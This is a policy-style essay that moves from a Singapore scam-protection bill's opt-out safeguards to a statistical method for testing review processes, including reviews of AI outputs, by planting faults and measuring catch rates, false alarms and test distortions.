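An advance opt-out would respect people who don't want this protection, but a fraudster could talk a victim into using it. Poa (2025), in *Speech on Protections from Scams Bill by NCMP Hazel Poa*, proposed a 30-day wait, an in-person request and compulsory counselling. These conditions would make it harder for a fraudster to get a quick payment through the opt-out, but they would not help people who opt out because they wrongly believe they could never fall for a scam.

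Sun replied that the orders are temporary and a last resort, and that people who keep paying after the maximum period must take responsibility. Around 90% of respondents to a public consultation supported the proposals, but people who wanted to protect a relative may have been especially likely to respond.

A clerk has no personal right to send the company's money to a stranger, and a reviewer has no right to approve a faulty output. Their employers can therefore require checks and delays that would be intrusive if the state imposed them on people spending their own savings.

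### Testing a review process

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch faults by planting some in their ordinary work. Suppose one output in 1,000 is normally faulty. Planting 40 faults at that rate takes 40,000 outputs, or four working weeks for ten reviewers who each handle 200 a day. With a fault in every fifth output, the test would take less than a day, but people miss fewer faults when faults are common, so the result would probably overstate how many they normally catch. Reviewers should keep their normal deadlines, since extra time could hide the problem the test is meant to find.

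If reviewers stop 30 of the 40 faults, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 60% to 86%. An employer that needs to stop 80% of faults could not tell whether the process was good enough. If reviewers stopped 300 out of 400, the interval would run from about 71% to 79%, so the process would probably fall short. Even if reviewers stopped all 40 out of 40, the interval would extend down to about 91%.

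These intervals assume that the results are independent. If four people review ten planted faults each, one careless reviewer could account for most of the misses, so the true uncertainty would be larger. The employer should include enough reviewers to see how much they differ.

The test should record noticing, suspicion, flagging and stopping separately. Reviewers could mark anything odd, estimate the chance of a real fault, and decide whether to tell someone. The organisation would also record whether the action went ahead. If ten faults got through review and reviewers had noticed nothing odd in eight of them, an automatic check might help. If they had suspected a fault in eight but told no one, making it easier to stop the action would be more useful.

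Asking reviewers what they suspect may make them more suspicious. To measure this, the employer could ask only a random half of the reviewers, about sound outputs as well as faulty ones, and compare how often each group stops a fault. It should collect the answers before revealing which faults it planted, so that hindsight doesn't bias what reviewers report.

The employer also needs to count false alarms. A reviewer who rejects everything will stop all 40 planted faults but make the process unusable. The employer needs to calculate a separate confidence interval for the false alarm rate and estimate how much time each false alarm takes up.

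### What planted faults can distort

Planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones, because testers can only plant faults they have thought of. A reviewer who catches every wrong date may still miss a subtle error that nobody on the testing team would recognise. Planting copies of real faults that earlier reviews missed can help, although a new AI system may fail in different ways.

The test can also change the performance it measures. If one output in 1,000 was already faulty, planting faults at the same rate doubles the number that reviewers see. Reviewers who know about the test may look harder while it lasts. An employer that plants faults all year may benefit from this extra care, but the results of a one-month test may not reflect how reviewers perform during the rest of the year.

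Reviewers may also notice a real fault, assume it was probably planted as a test, and see little harm in letting it through. The employer can reduce that risk by treating every flag as real until the reviewer has finished with it.

If reviewers approve a planted fault, someone also has to intercept it before it harms a customer. This check should catch only planted faults during the test, or the employer will not learn what happens when reviewers miss a real one. Reviewers who know about the check may also take less care, so the test could underestimate how well they perform without it.
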